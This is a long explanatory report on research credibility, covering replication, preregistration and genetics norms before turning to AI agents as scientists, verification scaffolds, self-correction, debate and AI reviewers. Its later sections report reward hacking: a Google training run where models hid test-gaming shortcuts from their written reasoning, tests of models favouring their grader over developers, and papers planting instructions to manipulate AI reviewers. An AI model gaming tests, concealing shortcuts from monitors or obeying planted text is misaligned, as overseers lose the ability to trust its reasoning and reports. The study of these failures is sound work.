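Two other parts of SCORE checked published results without collecting new data. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When researchers reran the original analysis of 143 papers, they got at least approximately the same result for 74%. The figure was 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing makes an analysis easier to repeat, but careful authors may also be more willing to share.

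For each of another 100 papers, at least five analysts reanalysed the original data, each choosing their own reasonable method. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. The analysts for each paper had the same data and question, so their disagreements came from choices of method that a single published analysis does not show.

Researchers don't always share their data and code, even when a journal requires it. *Science* adopted such a requirement in 2011. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study that later requested the data and code for 204 papers in that journal and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

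### Registering a plan in advance

Preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and analyses before the results are known, limits those choices. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures five unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the results can present that one as the main finding. A public record of the original main outcome lets readers notice the switch.

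Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the American government's heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. The American trial registry opened in 2000, and all the later trials had registered their main outcomes, while none of the earlier ones had.

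Among the later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If researchers had been free to present that as the main result, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. This makes outcome switching a plausible explanation of the early successes, though it doesn't prove that researchers switched outcomes in those trials.

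Nobody assigned these trials to register or not, so other changes around 2000 could explain part of the drop. By then patients were receiving better routine care, including statins, which left less room for a new drug to help. Earlier researchers may also have already found the most effective treatments. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo hadn't changed and industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the results.

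Registered reports are a stricter version of preregistration. Referees judge the question and methods before anyone collects data, so they can't favour positive findings, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. They found that 96% of the ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

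The 96% is implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with a power of 0.8 would support only 80% of them, and power in psychology has typically been well below that. Ordinary papers must therefore leave out many negative results or turn them into positive ones.

The rule may not account for the whole gap of 52 points. Authors choose whether to submit a registered report, and they may do so for hypotheses they doubt, since publication no longer depends on success. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which people often attempt because they doubt a finding. But even among the registered reports that were original studies, only 50% supported the hypothesis, compared with 39% of replications, so the share of replications alone can't explain the gap. A randomised trial would have to assign studies that authors had already planned to the new format at random.

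Preregistration also helps only if somebody compares the paper with the plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and added more than five undisclosed new outcomes each. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* and found that 25 had departed from their plans. Only one of those 25 disclosed every departure.

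### How genetics changed its rules

Genetics went further than psychology and changed several norms at once, and its record has been much better since. From the 1990s, researchers looking for the genes behind common diseases usually picked a "candidate" gene that seemed biologically plausible and tested it in a few hundred people. For depression, they often chose a gene that helps recycle serotonin, the brain chemical that many antidepressants affect. In a famous study of 847 young New Zealanders, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues (2003) reported that one version of this gene made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events.

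Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues (2002) reviewed 166 reported links between genes and diseases that researchers had studied at least three times, and found that only six had replicated consistently. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller (2011) found that 96% of the first reports of gene-environment interactions in psychiatry were positive, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

The newer approach, the genome-wide association study, tests variants across the whole genome without guessing which ones matter. With so many tests, the usual significance threshold of 0.05 can produce far more false findings than true ones. If 100 variants out of a million affect a disease, a study with a power of 0.8 would find 80 of them but also report about 50,000 false ones. Geneticists therefore adopted a threshold of 0.05 divided by a million, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, at which a study would produce a false positive only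 about one time in 20. Keeping the same power at that threshold takes about five times as many people. Leading journals also began to expect researchers to confirm their findings in a separate sample before publication.

Richard Border and colleagues (2019) then retested 18 of the old candidate genes, each of which had featured in at least ten studies of depression, in samples of between about 62,000 and 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the best-known variants affected depression, directly or in combination with stress or other experiences. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes, so experts' judgments about which genes were plausible had apparently been of no use.

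The new rules at first made findings harder to obtain. In 2013, a study of nearly 19,000 people found no variant for depression that met the threshold. Larger samples later produced findings that replicated. David Howard and colleagues (2019) identified 102 variants using data from about 800,000 people, and 87 of them held up in a separate sample of 1.3 million.

Geneticists can't have become much cleverer in those years, so this is one of the best cases for the power of norms. But cheap chips for reading genetic variants also helped, as did the money and large collaborations needed to recruit hundreds of thousands of people, all of which arrived at about the same time. A strict threshold applied to the old samples of a few hundred would have left geneticists with almost no findings, true or false. It is also easier to set one threshold for a million similar tests than to standardise research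 in social psychology, where every study has a different question and method.

### A retraction among the reformers

In 2023, reformers in psychology published apparent proof that better norms work there too. In *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) described a six-year project in which four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's studies. The laboratories used large samples, preregistration and detailed sharing of methods. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited the high rate to these practices. The Center for Open Science, whose director co-wrote the paper, presented it as a sign that the reforms were working.

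Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer examined the project's public records and objected. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had not preregistered the analyses behind the claim in the title, although they wrote that they had.

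The laboratories did run the replications, so the retraction doesn't show that the 16 effects were false. But the paper no longer counts as evidence for the reforms, and its design made it weak evidence anyway, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working in the ordinary way. The laboratories also chose which effects to put forward after pilot studies, and may have picked ones that were easy to replicate.

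The affair counts both for and against the reformers' norms. Authors who had spent years promoting preregistration misdescribed their own analyses, and neither they nor the referees corrected the mistake before publication. But the critics could prove the mistake because the project had left dated public records, which an ordinary paper of the 1990s would not have had.

### Whose failure, and whose success?

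People have made the same two arguments about the replication crisis as a whole. When critics treated the 2015 results as a defeat for psychology, the Open Science Collaboration replied that the project "demonstrates science behaving as it should". The Psychologist quotes Brian Nosek, one of the collaboration's leaders, calling the project an example of self-correction by a community of volunteers.

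The reply is partly right. A field that never repeated its studies would have had no crisis, yet it might have been less reliable than psychology. Low replication rates are therefore better evidence of how far to trust the old literature than of whether psychology is worse than fields that haven't checked. Psychologists themselves exposed the problem, using published methods, new data and open criticism.

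But the community also included the journals that printed the failed findings and the referees who had approved nearly all of them. Statisticians and psychologists had been complaining about small samples since the 1960s, so the correction took about half a century. It also depended on people who, as Nosek said, could expect little individual credit for the work. Smaldino and McElreath's model of competing laboratories suggests why a norm that relies on such people might not last without better rewards.

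Publishing a failed replication also doesn't ensure that later papers correct the mistake. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) tracked citations to studies that three large replication projects had tried to repeat. The findings that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and the gap didn't close after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later papers that cited a failed finding mentioned the failure.

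## Experiments that separate an AI model from its scaffold

Geneticists changed their rules and equipment at about the same time, but AI researchers can vary the base model and the scaffold separately.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, separated the model from its scaffold in scientific work, with more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. In four domains, the AI agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material or operating a real atomic force microscope. In a fifth, it planned how to synthesise a molecule within a budget. In the last three, which required more inquiry, it had to identify a molecule from its spectra, find out which metal ions were in a solution by adding reagents, or work out the hidden layout of a resistor network from measurements.

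The researchers tested three base models: GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are commercial, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download. Each model ran in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text. In tool calling, it requests tools through a structured interface. Both scaffolds then run the tool, add the result to the conversation and prompt the model for its next step, with a limit of 20 to 40 calls per task.

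The researchers gave each model a separate quiz on every domain to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability there. They then fitted a statistical model to the results of the runs to find out what predicted success. Of the variation that the statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the combination of domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the base model largely determines what such agents can do, and that better scaffolds alone can't repair their reasoning.

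### What the 1.5% leaves out

These shares depend on what the experiment varied. The three models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds were minimal and similar. Neither scaffold included a referee, a replication or a rule about how much evidence an agent needed before answering. A scaffold's share will look small when the scaffolds barely differ, just as blinding seems to make no difference in a laboratory where everybody works blind. The researchers acknowledge that they left out more elaborate scaffolds and that their scores measure only what minimal ones achieve, so the conclusion about scaffolds in general is hard to justify.

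Even the small difference between these two scaffolds mattered a lot for one model. The table shows the unweighted average of the paper's scores over all 17 combinations of domain and difficulty.

| Base model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

GPT-4o performs far better than GPT-OSS-120B in one scaffold and much worse in the other. GPT-OSS-120B went from 0% to 100% on the task of placing a molecule on a catalyst's surface. The researchers compared eight statistical models, but none allowed for the scaffold's effect to differ between base models. The 1.5% therefore combines a gain of 28 points with two small losses.

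GPT-OSS-120B's better results with tool calling may reflect problems with output format rather than a difference in reasoning. About 41% of its traces (the written records of its runs) contained malformed output, such as a missing closing tag in ReAct, and the researchers deliberately added no software to repair these errors.

Some of the 41.4% may reflect subjects that are hard for every model, because the estimates of reasoning ability differ between domains as well as between models. All three models scored 95% on the reasoning quiz for molecular simulation, and none scored above 31% on the one for spectra. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 30 points in both scaffolds, so the choice of base model clearly mattered a lot.

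### Ignored evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues also looked at how the agents reached their answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of ReAct traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or final commitments, and link the steps that depended on each other. They then searched the resulting diagrams for good and bad patterns.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
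| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and designed no test of it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real sample had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" but still submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

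The 68% is the share of traces that contained an unused result, not the share of evidence that the agents ignored. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks that followed a known procedure, where the agents generally did best, and lowest, at 60%, in tasks that required inquiry. Many of the unused results were probably harmless. The paper gives no rates for human scientists on the same tasks, but they would also overlook some evidence, since 88% of the later papers that cited a failed finding did not mention the failure.

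One of the tested models labelled the traces, which is a concern. On a sample of 25 traces, its labels agreed with people's 95.7% of the time, slightly more than people agreed with one another (92.6%). This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and an expert had adjusted the model's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own reading.

In another experiment, the researchers started agents with part of the transcript of an earlier successful run. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two good steps raised the success rate. On the inquiry and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This suggests that a good start doesn't make these models reason well for the rest of a task. But the transcripts supplied earlier steps and didn't check the later ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a referee would have achieved.

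All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them, but the problem may persist. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of the 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of the 8 with two other frontier models, agents reached results that looked right through reasoning that failed under other conditions. These samples are too small to show whether one model is worse than another.

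The agents were also unreliable across repeated trials. In the two chemistry domains that required inquiry, the chance that an agent would succeed every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts. That is roughly what to expect from an agent that succeeds half the time, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%. If something could reliably pick out a successful attempt, the same agent would succeed about 97% of the time when given five attempts, because that is the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

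### Generate, verify and revise

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a scaffold for this purpose and tested it on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. A single base model performs every role in the scaffold, with different instructions for each.

The model first writes a proof, then reviews and improves it. Next it acts as a grader, instructed to check the proof step by step and report every fault without fixing any. It must separate critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification. An optional step removes mistaken complaints. The model then revises the proof to address the remaining complaints and sends it back to the grader. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the grader five times.

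With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, scoring about 86%. In an earlier test by MathArena, an independent evaluator, the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose their own best one, scoring 32%, 21% and 38% respectively.

A university contest later that year was a cleaner test, because it took place after Huang and Yang had published their code and because MathArena, not the scaffold's developers, ran the scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the scaffold and 57.7% alone, equivalent to 3rd and 92nd place among 434 human contestants. The 37-point gain is larger than the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o in the 25,000-run study. This shows that a scaffold can matter as much as a change of model, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

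Some of the gain may come from extra thinking time rather than from checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per request, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt. Any further request would have given it more room to reason. Huang and Yang don't report a test with the same extra room but no grader.

They also don't measure how often the grader is wrong, although they say it rarely misses a critical error. If it misses a particular error 20% of the time, independently on each pass, all five passes will miss it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But if the error comes from something the model misunderstands, the fifth pass is no more likely to catch it than the first. A grader that wrongly faults a sound proof 10% of the time, again independently, will pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time, so it helps to review the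 grader's complaints.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) credits Aletheia, a Google agent with a similar scaffold, with extending the method from Olympiad problems to research mathematics. Aletheia has a separate generator, verifier and reviser. In an early trial, Tony Feng and colleagues ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. The verifier accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

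The verifier was better than this suggests. If it passed every correct answer, it also passed about 22% of the wrong ones (137 of 637). Only about 9% of the attempts were correct, so most of the answers it passed were still wrong. On contest problems where 58% of attempts are correct, about what Gemini 2.5 Pro scored alone, 87% of the answers the same verifier passed would be correct. Similarly, the odds that a replicated finding is true depend on how plausible it was beforehand.

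Revision isn't always necessary. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* mentions a system called Nomos that did very well on the 2025 Putnam, a university contest, without revising its solutions in response to criticism. Nomos wrote many solutions in parallel, scored them and combined the best.

Scaffolds for empirical science have also become more elaborate. *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a system called Albert, designed so that one agent chooses which hypothesis to test and another carries out the experiment without inventing its own research plan. But Ríos-García and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure how much of an agent's performance comes from its scaffold. Nobody seems to have tested a scaffold with a verifier in their eight domains, with either the old models or the newest ones, so how much scaffolds contribute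 to that kind of work is still unknown.

### Why self-correction failed in 2023

Huang and Yang's results would have surprised many researchers two years earlier, when models tended to make their answers worse by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) asked models to look for problems in their own answers without telling them whether the answers were right. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% when the researchers stopped it from revising answers that were already correct. This requires knowing the correct answers, and some earlier reports of successful self-correction had depended on this kind of help.

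A little algebra shows why an unaided review is risky. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the review, *f* the share of wrong answers that it fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Its accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)f$$

The review helps only if *f*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of answers the model gets right before the review, *f* is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and *s* is the share of right answers it spoils. The same review can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. A model that is right half the time gains whenever *f* is larger than *s*, but a model that is right 95% of the time has to be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

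Models in 2023 had trouble telling which of their answers needed fixing. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that they were poor at locating a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could often repair it once told where it was. They also gave in too easily when challenged. *Are You Sure?* (2023) challenged ten models on every answer, right or wrong. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

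External feedback avoids much of this trouble. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) lists people, software tools and other models as possible sources. A program that fails a well-designed test almost certainly contains a mistake, so a model that revises only after a failed test will spoil very few correct programs. This keeps *s* close to zero, so nearly any rate of repair is an improvement.

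The grader in Huang and Yang's scaffold provides no outside information, yet the scaffold seems to work. Its design probably helps. The grader checks a finished proof for specific faults, whereas a model asked "Are you sure?" has nothing definite to look for. The grader's report also identifies where the mistake is, which is information the 2023 models needed. But the base models have also improved a lot, and nobody has worked out how much each change contributed. One way to find out would be to run the same scaffold on GPT-4.

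### Turning a check into a habit

One reason for the improvement is that developers now train models to check their own work. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely, so the model can learn to check its work without being told to.

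Suppose a model rechecks its work in 20% of its attempts, and is right 60% of the time when it does and 40% of the time when it doesn't. In a simplified version of the method, the model learns to imitate only its successful attempts. Each round multiplies the odds of rechecking by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the rechecking rate rises from 20% to 27%, then to 36%, and reaches about 94% after ten rounds. Like the good wheel settings in the transmission chains, rechecking spreads because it improves results. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

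In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps without being prompted. In this report's terms, the same change in a person would be an external rule becoming a learned thinking skill.

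Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a model to correct its own answers to competition mathematics problems. Before training, a second attempt corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of all problems and spoiled a correct one on 15.8%, so accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, the second attempt corrected 5.8% and spoiled only 1.4%, so accuracy rose from 60% to 64.4%. Training mostly taught the model to leave correct answers alone, and made it only slightly better at repairing mistakes.

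Reinforcement learning also seems to depend on reasoning habits the model already has. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen model and a small Llama model the same reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. The Qwen model, which already checked its steps and backtracked before the training, improved much more. The Llama model caught up when the researchers showed it examples of this kind of reasoning before the reinforcement learning. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked about as well, so the model seems to have learned the habit of checking rather than the solutions.

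A trained habit doesn't give the model new information. A model that misunderstands what a signal in a spectrum means can misunderstand it again when it checks. The method also works best where a program can score the answer, as in mathematics and coding. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets the same reward for sound reasoning as for faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The particle-physics agents show that bad reasoning can produce results that look right.

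Another worry is that models might learn to do whatever their grader wants. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on copies of a model from different stages of its training. They taught each copy that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later stages were more likely to do what the grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the model or on how much training it has had, but we can't determine which from a single failed replication.

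### When a penalty falls on the reasoning

Ríos-García and colleagues suggest making good reasoning itself a training target. This would address lucky mistakes, but a training run at Google shows how this approach can go wrong.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means gaming the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. The model therefore risked a lower reward if it mentioned a shortcut in its reasoning than if it took the same shortcut without mentioning it.

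Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was becoming more honest. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

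In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the decline in the penalised run, but this evidence comes from only one pair of small runs, which nobody designed as an experiment. Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, so its reasoning became a worse guide to its behaviour, though still of some use.

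Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Written reasoning can also be less trustworthy when a model has more control over what it writes there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for it did not yet exist.

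The traces in the 25,000-run study include the tools' outputs as well as the agents' own words, but the labels for hypotheses, judgements and updates depend on what the agents wrote. A developer who used those labels as a reward could end up with a model that writes about testing hypotheses and revising beliefs but whose conclusions are no better supported than before. To detect this, someone would have to compare the model's written reasoning with its work, as Google did when it checked solutions for signs of shortcuts.

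## Experiments in which AI models check one another

Comparing a model's written reasoning with its work is slow, so developers often have another model do it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes this as a default way to oversee AI that relies on the rarely tested assumption that the two models make different mistakes. Groups of people often solve logic puzzles that most of their members fail alone, and researchers have tried to get the same benefit from groups of models.

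### Debate or a vote

In multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question separately. In the next round, each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning, then keeps or changes its own answer. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Du and colleagues found that this beat a single model answering once. But a debate also produces many more answers, and asking a model several times and taking the most common answer helps too.

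*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer was right 72% of the time on average. The best of nine debate formats reached 74%. Voting on the first answers, without debate, reached 77% and needed fewer answers than debating did. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%.

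They model an agent's belief as a bag of votes. Suppose the bag holds six votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a vote at random, and adds a matching vote to the bag for every answer it hears. A copy of the agent gives the right answer 60% of the time, which raises the share of right votes to 7/11, and the wrong answer 40% of the time, which lowers the share to 6/11. The average share is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 60%, the same as before. So debate can change individual agents' beliefs, but on average it doesn't bring them closer to the truth.

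This result assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. In the experiments with people, good arguments mattered a lot, and one person with the right answer often persuaded a whole group. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues in which debate can beat a vote under different assumptions.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting, using the same number of answers for each. In the debate, three copies of a model produced nine answers over three rounds, while the vote used nine separate answers. The table gives averages for 23 small, openly available models.

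| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Voting did better than debate on the common-sense questions, and on the others the difference could have been due to chance. During debates, agents made helpful changes to their answers about twice as often as harmful ones (7.6% of cases against 4.0%), mostly in the first exchange. But nine separate attempts did at least as well, and agents had to process 3.4 times as much text in debate because they reread one another's reasoning.

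Some published comparisons may understate how well debate performs because some models run out of room for the growing transcript and return blank answers, which count as wrong. This happened in the first version of one of Ferreira and colleagues' comparisons, where debate scored 1.8 points below voting. When the researchers gave those models more room, the gap almost disappeared.

A few studies slightly favour debate. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state. With ten calls to the model, debate was right 87.9% of the time and voting 86.7%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a small average advantage for debate, with many gains and losses cancelling out. Nearly all this evidence comes from small or older models, partly because the strongest models have little room to improve on such tests. Debate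 might still help those models on harder problems.

### The same wrong answers

A vote corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

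Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The best models may be converging on the same misconceptions. Another possible explanation is that strong models get the easy questions right, so the questions they miss may contain more traps and more faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share confident mistakes on science questions. It lists flawed questions and similar training as possible causes.

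Whatever their cause, shared errors limit how accurate a vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above about 95%. The average correlation between pairs of models had suggested that all of them would fail together less than half as often.

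Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

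The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.391). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together.

Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators is 5.8, which suggests that people's errors are much less alike. However, the answer key came from the human majority, so any mistake that most people shared counted as correct. The panel also did no better than its best member, but this comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows beforehand which model will be best. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on this set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

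Agreement among three reviewers is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose three reviewers each receive the same 100 sound papers and 100 with a fatal flaw. Each reviewer approves every sound paper and misses the flaw in 30 of the others, so 100 of the 130 papers each one approves are sound, or 77%. If the reviewers miss flaws independently, only about 3 flawed papers get past all of them (100 × 0.3³), and 97% of the papers with three approvals are sound. If they all miss the same 30 flaws, the figure stays at 77%.

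Now suppose that the three reviewers always reach the same verdict on 40 of the flawed papers and judge the other 60 independently. The correlation between their misses is then 0.4, close to Kohli's average. All three miss 12 of the first 40 and 1.6 of the other 60, so about 14 flawed papers receive three approvals, and only 88% of the papers with three approvals are sound. Adding reviewers of the same kind could never catch those 12.

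### Teams with a coordinator

Agents can divide a task among themselves instead of all answering the same question. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models and equal computing budgets. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. The table shows average success rates on four of the benchmarks.

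| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. Making a wall in the computer game Minecraft doesn't divide up this way. A single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the team used up its budget on messages. Across all six benchmarks, teams did about as well as single agents on average, but they tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

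The paper also reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong results. Averaged over four of the benchmarks, single agents failed 53% of tasks and independent teams failed 63%, or about 1.2 times as many. The independent teams also didn't vote, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. The comparison therefore suggests that some check is better than none, but not that a coordinator catches more errors than a vote would.

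### AI referees

In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference used AI models as both the main authors and the reviewers of its papers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6, using the same instructions. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48.

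The three models' average scores differed greatly, at 2.3 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.2 for Gemini. The correlation between each pair of models' scores averaged 0.48, so the models agreed to some extent about which papers were better. On the 79 papers that people also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.9 points on average, Claude's by 1.1 and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their favourable results.

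The AI reviewers caught real problems, such as a number in the text that contradicted a table. But the organisers can't show how often the AI reviewers rejected good work, because no human expert reviewed the other 174 papers. The organisers also used separate automated checks. One searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one possible fabrication in more than half of the papers. Another found two papers that contained instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers.

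AI reviewers have found more planted errors than human referees did in similar tests, but a fabricated study may contain no visible error. *BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on papers that an AI agent had written to be convincing but unsound. The reviewers accepted many of them, and often recommended acceptance despite raising concerns about a paper's integrity. In one test of detection, OpenAI's o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the genuine ones, while GPT-4.1 flagged none of either. Both models are now old, but a better model would also struggle to tell from the text alone whether an experiment took place.

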